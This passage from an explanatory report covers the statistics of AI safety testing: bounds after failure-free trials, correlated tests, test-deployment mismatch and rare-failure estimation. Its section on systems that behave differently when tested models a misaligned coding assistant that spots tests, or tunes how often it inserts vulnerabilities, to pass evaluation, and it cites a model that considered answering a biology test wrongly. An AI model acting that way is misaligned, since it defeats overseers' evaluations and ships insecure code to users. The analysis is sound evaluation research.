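If the unsafe rate is 0.3%, the safe rate is 0.01% and L = 100, a regulator who thinks the two rates equally likely needs 1,586 clean trials. The requirement falls to 830 trials if the prior odds are nine to one in favour of safety, and rises to 2,343 if they are nine to one against. A run of 1,000 clean trials justifies release only if L × O is at most about 18, which for L = 100 means a prior probability of at most 15% that the system is unsafe.

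Kaur's rule replaces the conventional 5% with interpretable numbers, but it requires a prior again. It also assumes every system has one of two failure rates, so a regulator has to decide what counts as unsafe before using it. A sensible approach is to use the exact bound as a minimum standard for all developers, and Kaur's rule to decide how much stricter the standard should be for a dangerous category. The regulator should set the prior odds, rather than the developer.

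### What developers report

Even the exact bound needs two whole numbers, the failures and the trials, which every developer has when it runs the test. Kaur looked for them in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Only one result in the nine documents included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover models released since then.

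Kaur proposes that developers fill in a form for each category of harm and each model. The form would record the trial unit, the exact counts, the exact 95% bound, the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and the loss ratio and prior odds behind the evidence threshold. It would also record how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. Separately, she recommends that developers register their categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before they decide on deployment.

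The form has no field for the number of versions the developer tried or for the rule that ended the test. The developer with five versions would still appear to have a clean run and a valid bound, even with every other field filled in correctly. The form should include both items, and registration before the first trial would make them checkable.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to publish advice on evaluation statistics. Its February report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), argues for stating a statistical model openly. According to the agency's announcement, *New Report*, evaluators often confuse a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark with its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The two need different error bars. A run without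 failures on a fixed set of prompts completely answers a question about those prompts, but it is only a sample of the wider set. All the bounds above concern the wider set.

The report applies a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression, to 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, and often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. The announcement covers accuracy but does not mention rare failures. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, breaks down after a run with no failures, because the best-fitting failure rate is zero and its log-odds are minus infinity.

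NIST has also drafted practices for automated benchmark tests, including how to analyse and report the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

Drug regulation has moved further towards combining priors with error rates. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), on trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections approved in 2022. The main analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally included data from an earlier Rebyota trial. When companies borrow results from adults for a trial in children, the FDA considers it critical to ask how relevant the adult data are.

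Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft as both permitting Bayesian methods and expecting companies to state their criteria for success, justify the prior, and work out the design's operating characteristics in advance, often by simulation. These characteristics are the chances that the design will lead to approval under various assumptions about the truth, so companies that use a Bayesian analysis still have to show its frequentist error rates.

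An AI developer could do the same with very little work. Suppose it plans to run 1,000 trials, use a uniform prior and claim that the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% probability. It could make that claim only if no trial failed. The chance of that is 90.5% if the system's true failure rate is 0.01%, 36.8% if it is 0.1%, 5.0% if it is 0.3% and 0.7% if it is 0.5%. A regulator who saw these figures before the test could accept or reject the plan without having to agree with the prior.

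## When tests are not independent draws from deployment

Every bound so far assumes that trials are independent and come from deployment conditions. When a test breaks these assumptions, the error can be larger than any caused by choosing the wrong default prior. After 1,000 clean trials, switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper bound from 0.30% to 0.19%. If the trials come from 40 prompt templates with mildly correlated results, the correct bound is about 0.61%. If the failure rate in deployment could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than in the test, the correct bound is about 1.1%. Exact confidence intervals don't avoid the problem, because they rely on the same likelihood.

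### Prompts from the same template

Test writers often produce prompts by filling in templates, so 1,000 prompts may be 25 variations on each of 40 templates. A model that fails on one variation will probably fail on others. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results from the same template agree. It is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if all 25 always agree.

The usual correction is the design effect,

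1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials per template. This is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the observed failure rate. In an example from Kaur, m is 25 and ρ is 0.1, which gives a design effect of 3.4. The 1,000 trials then estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 1,000/3.4, or 294, independent trials.

It is tempting to put 294 into the formula for a clean run, which gives an upper bound of 1.0%. Kaur advises against this, because the design effect is an approximation for the variance and the exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This is the hierarchical model from earlier, with templates in place of categories, a mean failure rate of p, and r = 1/ρ − 1, or 9 here. The probability that all 25 variations of one template pass is

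(1 − 9p/9) × (1 − 9p/10) × … × (1 − 9p/33).

Raising this to the 40th power gives the probability of a clean run, and setting that to 5% gives an upper bound of 0.61%.

| Correlation within a template (ρ) | Effective sample size | Bound from the effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 294 | 1.0% | 0.61% |
| 0.3 | 122 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 77 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
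| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The two methods differ because templates with many failures account for most of the variance, while the chance of a clean run depends only on how many templates have any failures. At ρ = 0.1 and low failure rates, a template with any failures has about two on average, so a clean run is equivalent to about half as many independent trials, rather than the 29% that the variance method gives.

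The value of ρ alone doesn't determine the bound. If a tenth of the templates were all-or-nothing and the rest had independent results, ρ would also be 0.1, but the bound would be only 0.33%. The 1.0% from the effective sample size is close to the highest bound that any pattern with this correlation can give, so it is at least cautious.

Testers also can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because they can't tell whether failures cluster until they see some. They need an estimate from another source, such as an earlier model that failed on some of the same templates.

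The exact interval also loses its coverage guarantee. If ρ is 0.1 and the true failure rate is just above 0.299%, the test has a 23% chance of showing no failures, compared with 5% under independence. The tester's upper bound is then too low in at least 23% of tests, so coverage is at most 77%. With independent trials, coverage never fell below about 85%, even with the Jeffreys prior.

### An unclear unit in the Claude 2 model card

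Correlation is also a problem when testers sample several responses to the same prompt. In the Claude 2 example from 2023, testers sampled five responses per prompt, and four prompts produced at least one harmful response. Between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were therefore harmful, a failure rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. According to Kaur, the card mentions that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. That would be very unlikely if the responses were independent and each had a typical failure rate near 1%. Treating all the responses as separate trials would therefore overstate the evidence.

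More recent disclosures can be clearer about what counts as one test. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that its honesty tests for Claude Sonnet 5.5 included about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. But using the same reviewer throughout also correlates errors across sessions, because a kind of lie that the reviewer can't detect will go uncounted in all of them.

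### Conservative bounds for correlated tests

An assessor may suspect that the trials are correlated without knowing how strongly. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate p and the probability λ that one failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals p, the trials are independent. A higher λ makes failures cluster, and a lower one makes failures and passes alternate more often. The probability of a clean run is

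(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1).

When λ is 1, this is 1 − p however long the test is, because the system either passes every trial or fails every trial.

As before, the assessor gives a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most t. They now also state how likely they think it is that the trials are negatively correlated, and how likely that they are positively correlated. Doubts about negative correlation barely affect the result of a clean test. A probability φ of positive correlation matters much more, because the worst prior puts it on a system with λ = 1 and a failure rate just above t. If the assessor rules out negative correlation and φ is at most 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence after n clean trials is

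θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − t)^n + φ(1 − t)].

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Clean trials | Certain of independence | 1% chance of positive correlation | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.999% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
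| 100,000 | over 99.999% | 0.4% | 0.08% |

With a 1% doubt, confidence peaks at about 98% after 4,500 trials and then falls towards zero. It falls because a system that fails once in 10,000 trials is very unlikely to pass 100,000 independent trials, while a perfectly correlated system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 99.9% chance of passing them all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall for assessors who had full beta priors for the failure rate and a 5% doubt in each direction. They point out that frequentist confidence has the same weakness, because if λ is 1, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 trials has just under a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

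The 2023 paper also shows that a small doubt about independence can change a bound sharply. After 100,000 clean tests, an assessor who is certain of independence can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0047%. If the assessor instead assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, Salako and Zhao put that bound at 10%. Their formula gives about 26%, using the 70% prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 that their other figures imply. Reducing the doubt to 0.25% lowers the bound to 0.008%. The jump occurs because, beyond a certain point, the doubt alone accounts for the entire 1% chance of error that a 99% claim allows.

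These results are a reason to investigate the correlation, not to stop testing early. λ can be 1 only if a single cause decides the outcome of the whole test. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test inputs might all happen to be easy, or that the scoring procedure might miss failures. A tester can check the scoring by planting known failures, and can reset the system between trials so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. If these steps justify a λ of at most 0.9, failures come in runs of ten or fewer on average, and the upper bound after 1,000 clean trials is at most 2.9%. That is ten times the usual bound, but it falls as the test gets longer.

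Confidence also doesn't collapse if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the system never fails. With a 1% chance of positive correlation, confidence then rises towards 98.9%. A few failures can also help, because a mixture of passes and failures rules out a λ of 1. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty after enough further trials without failure, provided that the assessor's initial doubts about independence were not too strong.

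### When users make different requests

Independent trials can still come from the wrong conditions. The simplest case is a test that covers the same classes of request as deployment, but in different proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) re-weights test results by how often each class is expected to occur in operation. This is sensible when there are some failures, but when there are none, the re-weighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights, and the mismatch affects only the upper bound on that rate.

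*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) calculates that effect for systems such as nuclear reactor protection. To get an approximate 95% bound, the tester divides each class's share of real use by its number of clean tests, takes the largest result and multiplies it by three. In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, one of which has only six tests. If real use has the same mix as the test, the bound is 0.10%. If that class makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the exact bound is 4.0%, because six clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 39% within the class. Running 300 more tests on the rare class, 10% of the original total, lowers the bound to 0.22%.

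This calculation assumes that each class has the same failure rate in testing and deployment. Without some such assumption, a clean test places no bound on the deployment rate, as Kaur's extreme case showed. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks. A model may well fail less often on ordinary queries than on prompts written to break it.

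### A prior on the ratio of deployment rate to test rate

One way to state the missing assumption is to write

deployment failure rate = R × test failure rate,

and choose a prior for R. Suppose the tester thinks that deployment is as likely to be easier than the test as harder, so the median of R is 1, and uses a normal distribution for its logarithm. The table combines this with a uniform prior on the test failure rate and shows the 95% upper bound on the deployment rate.

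| 90% range for R | After 1,000 clean trials | After 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.30% | 0.030% |
| 1/3 to 3 | 0.44% | 0.044% |
| 1/10 to 10 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1/100 to 100 | 8.3% | 0.83% |

The median of R is 1 in every row, so the bound rises only because R is more uncertain. With a range of 1/10 to 10, the tester needs about 3,600 clean trials to reach the 0.30% bound that 1,000 would give if R were known to be 1.

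Longer tests lower the bound in every row because they lower the estimate of the test failure rate, p. They can't reduce the uncertainty about R, because the probability of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, depends only on p. The posterior for R therefore equals the prior, and the bound in the third row stays about 3.6 times as high as in the first, however long the test is.

This assumes that the tester's beliefs about R and the test failure rate are independent. If the tester's beliefs about R and the deployment rate are independent instead, a clean run makes high values of R more likely, because an easy test is one explanation for the lack of failures.

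Evidence about R has to come from systems that have failed in both testing and deployment. Suppose an earlier model failed ten times in 10,000 tests and 30 times in 10,000 monitored uses. The estimate of R is then three, with a 90% range of roughly 1.6 to 5.5. The tester still has to argue that R is similar for the new model, which is harder if its developer trained it on prompts like those in the test.

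A single ratio also can't describe failures that occur only in deployment, because it implies a deployment failure rate of zero whenever the test failure rate is zero. If the tester thinks there is a 10% chance that such failures occur in at least 1% of uses, no number of clean tests can bring the 95% bound below 1%.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

A system that recognises tests can produce this kind of failure. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. Nobody has to plan this behaviour. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast replication by measuring it in particular test episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly only in those episodes.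 Kovařík and colleagues also cite a case in which the language model Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers in a biology test, reasoned that it was probably facing a test of its behaviour, and then answered correctly.

In one analysis, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. In the simplest calculation, a misaligned assistant inserts a vulnerability in 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or 0.004%, so a clean run reduces the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

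Now suppose there is a probability w that a misaligned assistant recognises every test and writes secure code until deployment. The probability that a misaligned assistant passes becomes

w + (1 − w) × 0.99^1000,

which is almost exactly w. After the clean run, the probability of misalignment is about w/(1 + w). This is 1% if w is 1%, 9% if w is 10%, and 33% if w is 50%. A longer test would not noticeably change these figures. A 10% chance of recognition therefore raises the final probability of misalignment about 2,000-fold, although the tester's prior for misalignment is still 50%.

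The frequentist guarantee fails as well, because a system that recognises every test passes every time, whatever its failure rate in deployment.

Making tests indistinguishable from deployment helps, but a strategic system can still adapt to the length of the test. In another version of the example, a misaligned assistant can't tell the two apart, so it chooses a single rate of inserting vulnerabilities. It gains from each vulnerability in deployment but gains nothing if the company detects one in testing. Its best choice is a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and an average of ten vulnerabilities in deployment if it passes. If the company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, a clean run lowers that probability to 27%. If the company ran 10,000 tests, the assistant would lower its rate to about 1 in 10,000 and still pass about 37% of the time.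 The expected number of vulnerabilities after passing would fall to one, but a clean run would still leave a 27% probability of misalignment.

Running more tests can be useless even if the system never recognises a test, because it may recognise some real tasks as deployment. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign of deployment, such as an event that the company couldn't have staged. A misaligned assistant may do best by inserting vulnerabilities only when it sees such a sign and writing secure code otherwise. It would pass any number of tests and still produce about 100 vulnerable programs in 10,000 uses. If tests often contain signs that they are tests but real tasks rarely contain signs of deployment, the assistant may do best by inserting vulnerabilities whenever it sees neither kind of sign. The company can then catch it in tests that contain no signs, and running more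 tests improves the odds.

Kovařík and colleagues present these as simplified models and warn against applying their results directly to real systems. They consider the objection that developers may always be able to make tests realistic enough, or to detect scheming by examining a model's internals. They reply that both claims are predictions about how future methods will perform on future systems, so developers need to build the methods and test them. Until then, evaluators have to estimate w from evidence other than the test score, such as experiments on how well the model can tell test inputs from real ones.

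Monitoring after release can provide evidence that a longer test can't. If w is 10% and the assistant inserts vulnerabilities in 1% of real tasks, 1,000 clean uses would reduce the probability of misalignment from 9% to less than 1 in 200,000. But this works only if the company can recognise a vulnerability, and a misaligned assistant would on average insert its first after about 100 uses, in code that may already be running.

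## Estimating rates too low to count directly

A run of 1,000 trials with no failures gives the same result 1,000 times, so the prior strongly influences estimates of very low failure rates. Tests that record more than pass or fail can distinguish between much lower rates. Importance sampling samples outputs from a version of the system altered to fail more often, then corrects for the difference. Extreme-value extrapolation measures a failure probability for each query and extrapolates the pattern in the highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. Both methods depend less on a prior for the failure rate, but they need an assumption about failures that the test never sampled, and the data provide only a partial check on that assumption.

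### Information in a trial that passes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose an output fails if it contains a forbidden token. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can go through each output and add up the forbidden token's probability at each step, stopping if the token appears. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show that the average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Every output contributes a positive number, even if the token never appears. If the sums for 1,000 outputs without the token average 2 in a million, the tester can estimate the failure rate as 2 in a million without using a prior.

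The average can still be far too low if the sample misses rare contexts where failure is much more likely. Suppose one output in 10,000 leads to a context where the token has a 10% chance of appearing. These contexts add 10 in a million to the failure rate, making it six times the estimate, but a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of including none of them. Using the average therefore replaces the prior with an assumption that rare contexts contribute little to the failure rate.

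Most failures have no such shortcut. Whether an agent's actions were destructive usually depends on the whole sequence, so the tester has to see some failures to estimate their rate.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that the real system produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the altered version does. The tester draws N outputs from the altered version and calculates

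estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The ratio p/q is the output's weight. If the altered version produces a failure 1,000 times as often as the real system does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaged over repeated tests, the estimate equals the true rate, as long as the altered version can produce every failure that the real system can.

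For example, suppose a system has two kinds of failure, A and B, and a total failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The table shows two altered versions that a tester might use.

| | Real system | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Probability of B | 9 in 100,000 | 45% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weight of each A | | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
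| Weight of each B | | 0.0002 | 9 |

With the first version, about 500 of 1,000 outputs fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 3% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 10 million trials to be as precise.

The second version also fails half the time, but it has a 99% chance of never producing B in 1,000 outputs. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single B adds 9/1,000 to the estimate and makes it about 90 times too high. These errors cancel out over many tests, but a tester who runs only one will usually get the low estimate.

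The tester also couldn't detect this problem from the calculated standard error. Every failure in the sample has the same weight, so the usual formula gives a standard error of 3% of the estimate and a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 1.06 in 100,000. The true standard error is 900% of the failure rate, compared with 316% for 1,000 direct trials.

Yang and colleagues split the estimator's variance into two parts, which explains the difference. Relative to the square of the true rate, the variance is

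(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of altered outputs that fail and D measures how far their mix of failures differs from the real system's. Both altered versions have an r of about one half. D is zero for the first and about 40,500 for the second. A tester can only estimate D from the failures in the sample, and the failures that make it large are usually missing. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues warn that their own check on the weights can't certify that the altered version covers every kind of failure.

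One safeguard is to draw each output from the real system with probability one half and from the altered version otherwise. If q is an output's probability under this mixture, no weight can exceed 2. If none of 1,000 outputs then fails, the failure rate is at most 0.6% with 95% confidence, no matter which failures the altered version misses. That is twice the bound from a direct test, because only about half of the outputs came from the real system. Without the safeguard, a sample with no failures gives an estimate and a standard error of zero, the same misleading result the textbook margin of error gives when a direct test finds no failures.

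### Harmful answers from five language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to 313 harmful requests and five openly available models. They first showed how much a single answer per request can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

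They then estimated the rate for each request from 1,000 answers by an altered model and compared it with the rate in the 10,000 direct samples. The two rates generally agreed. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

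The evidence is weaker for lower rates, because 10,000 direct samples can't give a nonzero estimate below 1 in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the direct samples contained no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models by this measure, that was 82% of the requests. Leaving them out biases the benchmark upward. If a request's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the direct samples contain no harmful answer 37% of the time, and when they contain at least one, they overstate the rate by 58% on average.

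Angell and colleagues report some estimates that are far too low for them to check. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, and an ordinary rewording raised it to 0.15%. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero, but one rewording had a rate of 14%. Even if the zero was accurate for the exact wording, it would be a poor guide to what users with the same question would see.

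These are point estimates. A tester could calculate an interval from the weights, but it would have the same weakness as the interval in the example with A and B.

### Checking estimates against known rates

Yang and colleagues chose most of their events so that they could calculate the true rates accurately. They studied 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. In the main experiment, each event was a particular token appearing in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. The sums described earlier gave reference rates down to about one in a billion, with standard errors of around 1% for the rarest events. Direct sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to measure a rate that low with a standard error of 10%.

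For each event, an altered model was trained on 38,400 of its own outputs, and fresh outputs were then drawn for the estimate. For a typical GPT-2 event rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates from 128 fresh outputs were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. The table shows how many outputs were needed to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. The last column includes the outputs used in training, and the first row is an average over ten events.

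| Event in GPT-2 | True rate | Direct outputs | Importance-sampling outputs | Saving in computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 50-token text | 1 in 10 to 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 33,000 | 99,000 | 256 | 1.4 times |
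| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 12,000 | 37,000 | 640 | None (0.56) |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | None (0.02) |

Direct sampling took less compute than importance sampling for six of the ten three-token events once training was included. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for rates too low to estimate realistically by direct sampling.

These tests probably favour the method, because the training signal was the probability of the target tokens themselves. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, the tester would need a substitute signal, perhaps the probability of a delete command. Yang and colleagues explain that the signal can include harmless cases, since the final scoring removes them. But if the signal misses some kinds of failure, training can make them too rare in the altered model, as happened to B in the second altered version.

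Yang and colleagues count an estimate of zero as an infinite error, which is sensible when the true rate is known to be positive. They also tested a rival sampling method by Dorman and colleagues, which recorded no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Without the reference rates, a tester could have mistaken those results for evidence of safety.

Comparing repeated estimates with a known rate shows how accurate the method is, but doesn't give an interval for a failure whose rate is unknown. A tester could use the factor of 15 as a prior for the method's error. An estimate of 1 in 100 million would then give a range from about 1 in 1.5 billion to 1 in 7 million. As with a prior from an earlier model, the tester would have to argue that the new failure resembles the ones in the experiment.

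### Extending the highest values to more queries

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate for a given query. A deployed system also receives queries that the testers never tried, and some may be much more likely to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the worst of these queries will be to cause one.

They start with a failure probability P for each test query and convert it to a score,

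ψ = −ln(−ln P),

which keeps the queries in the same order but can take any value. Extreme-value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel family. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a straight line:

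ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

The paper fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds. That score is −(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative. (The paper prints b with the opposite sign.) Converting the score back to a probability gives Q(n), the forecast for the worst of n queries. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor.

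Suppose a tester runs 1,000 queries once each and sees no failures. More detailed measurements show that one query in 100 has a failure probability Q above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a Q above 1 in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast failure probability for the worst query is 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

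This calculation can't use pass-or-fail results from one run per query, because an estimated probability of zero has no finite score. If the tester estimates the probabilities by direct sampling, the model has to fail at least once on at least ten queries. That could require half a million outputs, with 500 samples for each of 1,000 queries. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates as inputs instead.

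### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, which were 10 to 900 times larger. They then compared the forecasts with the highest probabilities they observed. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions.

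To keep the computation manageable, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. This understates the risk, since a model can convey the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those containing a relevant keyword. When the worst test query had a failure probability below 50% but the worst deployment query had one above 50%, the forecast was also above 50% in 75% of cases.

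In the main experiment, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

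Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. This forecast combines the measured and extrapolated failure probabilities of individual queries, unlike the predictive probability after a clean run. The forecast chance can be high even if no single query is especially likely to produce a failure. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

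Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts based on ten values are sensitive to which queries are in the test, and that a test may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. They did not study differences between test and deployment queries. Their method gives a point forecast, and they leave uncertainty estimates and tests of the tail's shape to later work. Still, they expect it to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because an error in the assumed shape distorts the forecast more the further it extrapolates.

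### What a prior on the tail's shape would add

The three extreme-value families differ in a shape parameter, ξ. In the Gumbel family, ξ is zero and the score rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Each rise is larger than the last if ξ is positive and smaller if it is negative. The table continues the earlier example with three values of ξ that all match the same two measured points.

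| Shape (ξ) | Worst of 10,000 queries | Worst of 100,000 | Worst of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.42% |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 0.22% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.79% | 17% | 71% |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of ten for 10,000 queries and about 170 for a million. If ξ is −0.2, no query would have a failure probability above about 1%, no matter how many queries users sent.

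Ten values are too few to determine which shape is right. An estimate of ξ from ten values has a standard error of about 0.3 by the usual large-sample formula, so all three shapes in the table would fit typical data. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires about 100 values from the tail, or the top 1% of 10,000 queries.

A tester could put a prior on ξ instead of fixing it at zero. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 68% range for the worst of a million queries would be 0.42% to 71%, before allowing for error in the two measured points. The ten highest values would narrow this range only slightly. The prior would replace the single figure of 6.5% with an interval that shows how little the test has established, though it wouldn't make the forecast more accurate. Testers could base such a prior on earlier models they had measured on many more queries.

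Angell and colleagues use only the observed distribution of failure probabilities, so they don't have to choose a shape. If F is the share of test queries with a failure probability at or below some threshold, they forecast a probability of 1 − Fⁿ that at least one of n new queries will exceed that threshold. This worked well when they randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a deployment set. But there were about 25 versions of each request, so almost every request in the deployment set probably had another version in the test set.

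Without a tail assumption, a forecast of zero is only weak evidence that new queries won't exceed the threshold. If none of 1,000 test queries exceeds it, F is 1 at the threshold and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. But by the same calculation as for a clean run, up to 0.3% of all queries could exceed the threshold, so the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 could be as high as 95%. Choosing a tail shape makes the forecast positive, but it can't reveal a separate class of queries that behaves differently. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a class that always fails, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the class, and the ten highest scores would then show no sign of it.

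### Estimates from the structure of the model

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk of a failure without finding one, by modelling how activity passes through the network's layers. In its illustration, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. The probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 1 in 10^40, if the features are independent, but 1% if they always occur together. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related at their extremes, which is hard to learn from ordinary inputs. The Center reports that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments.
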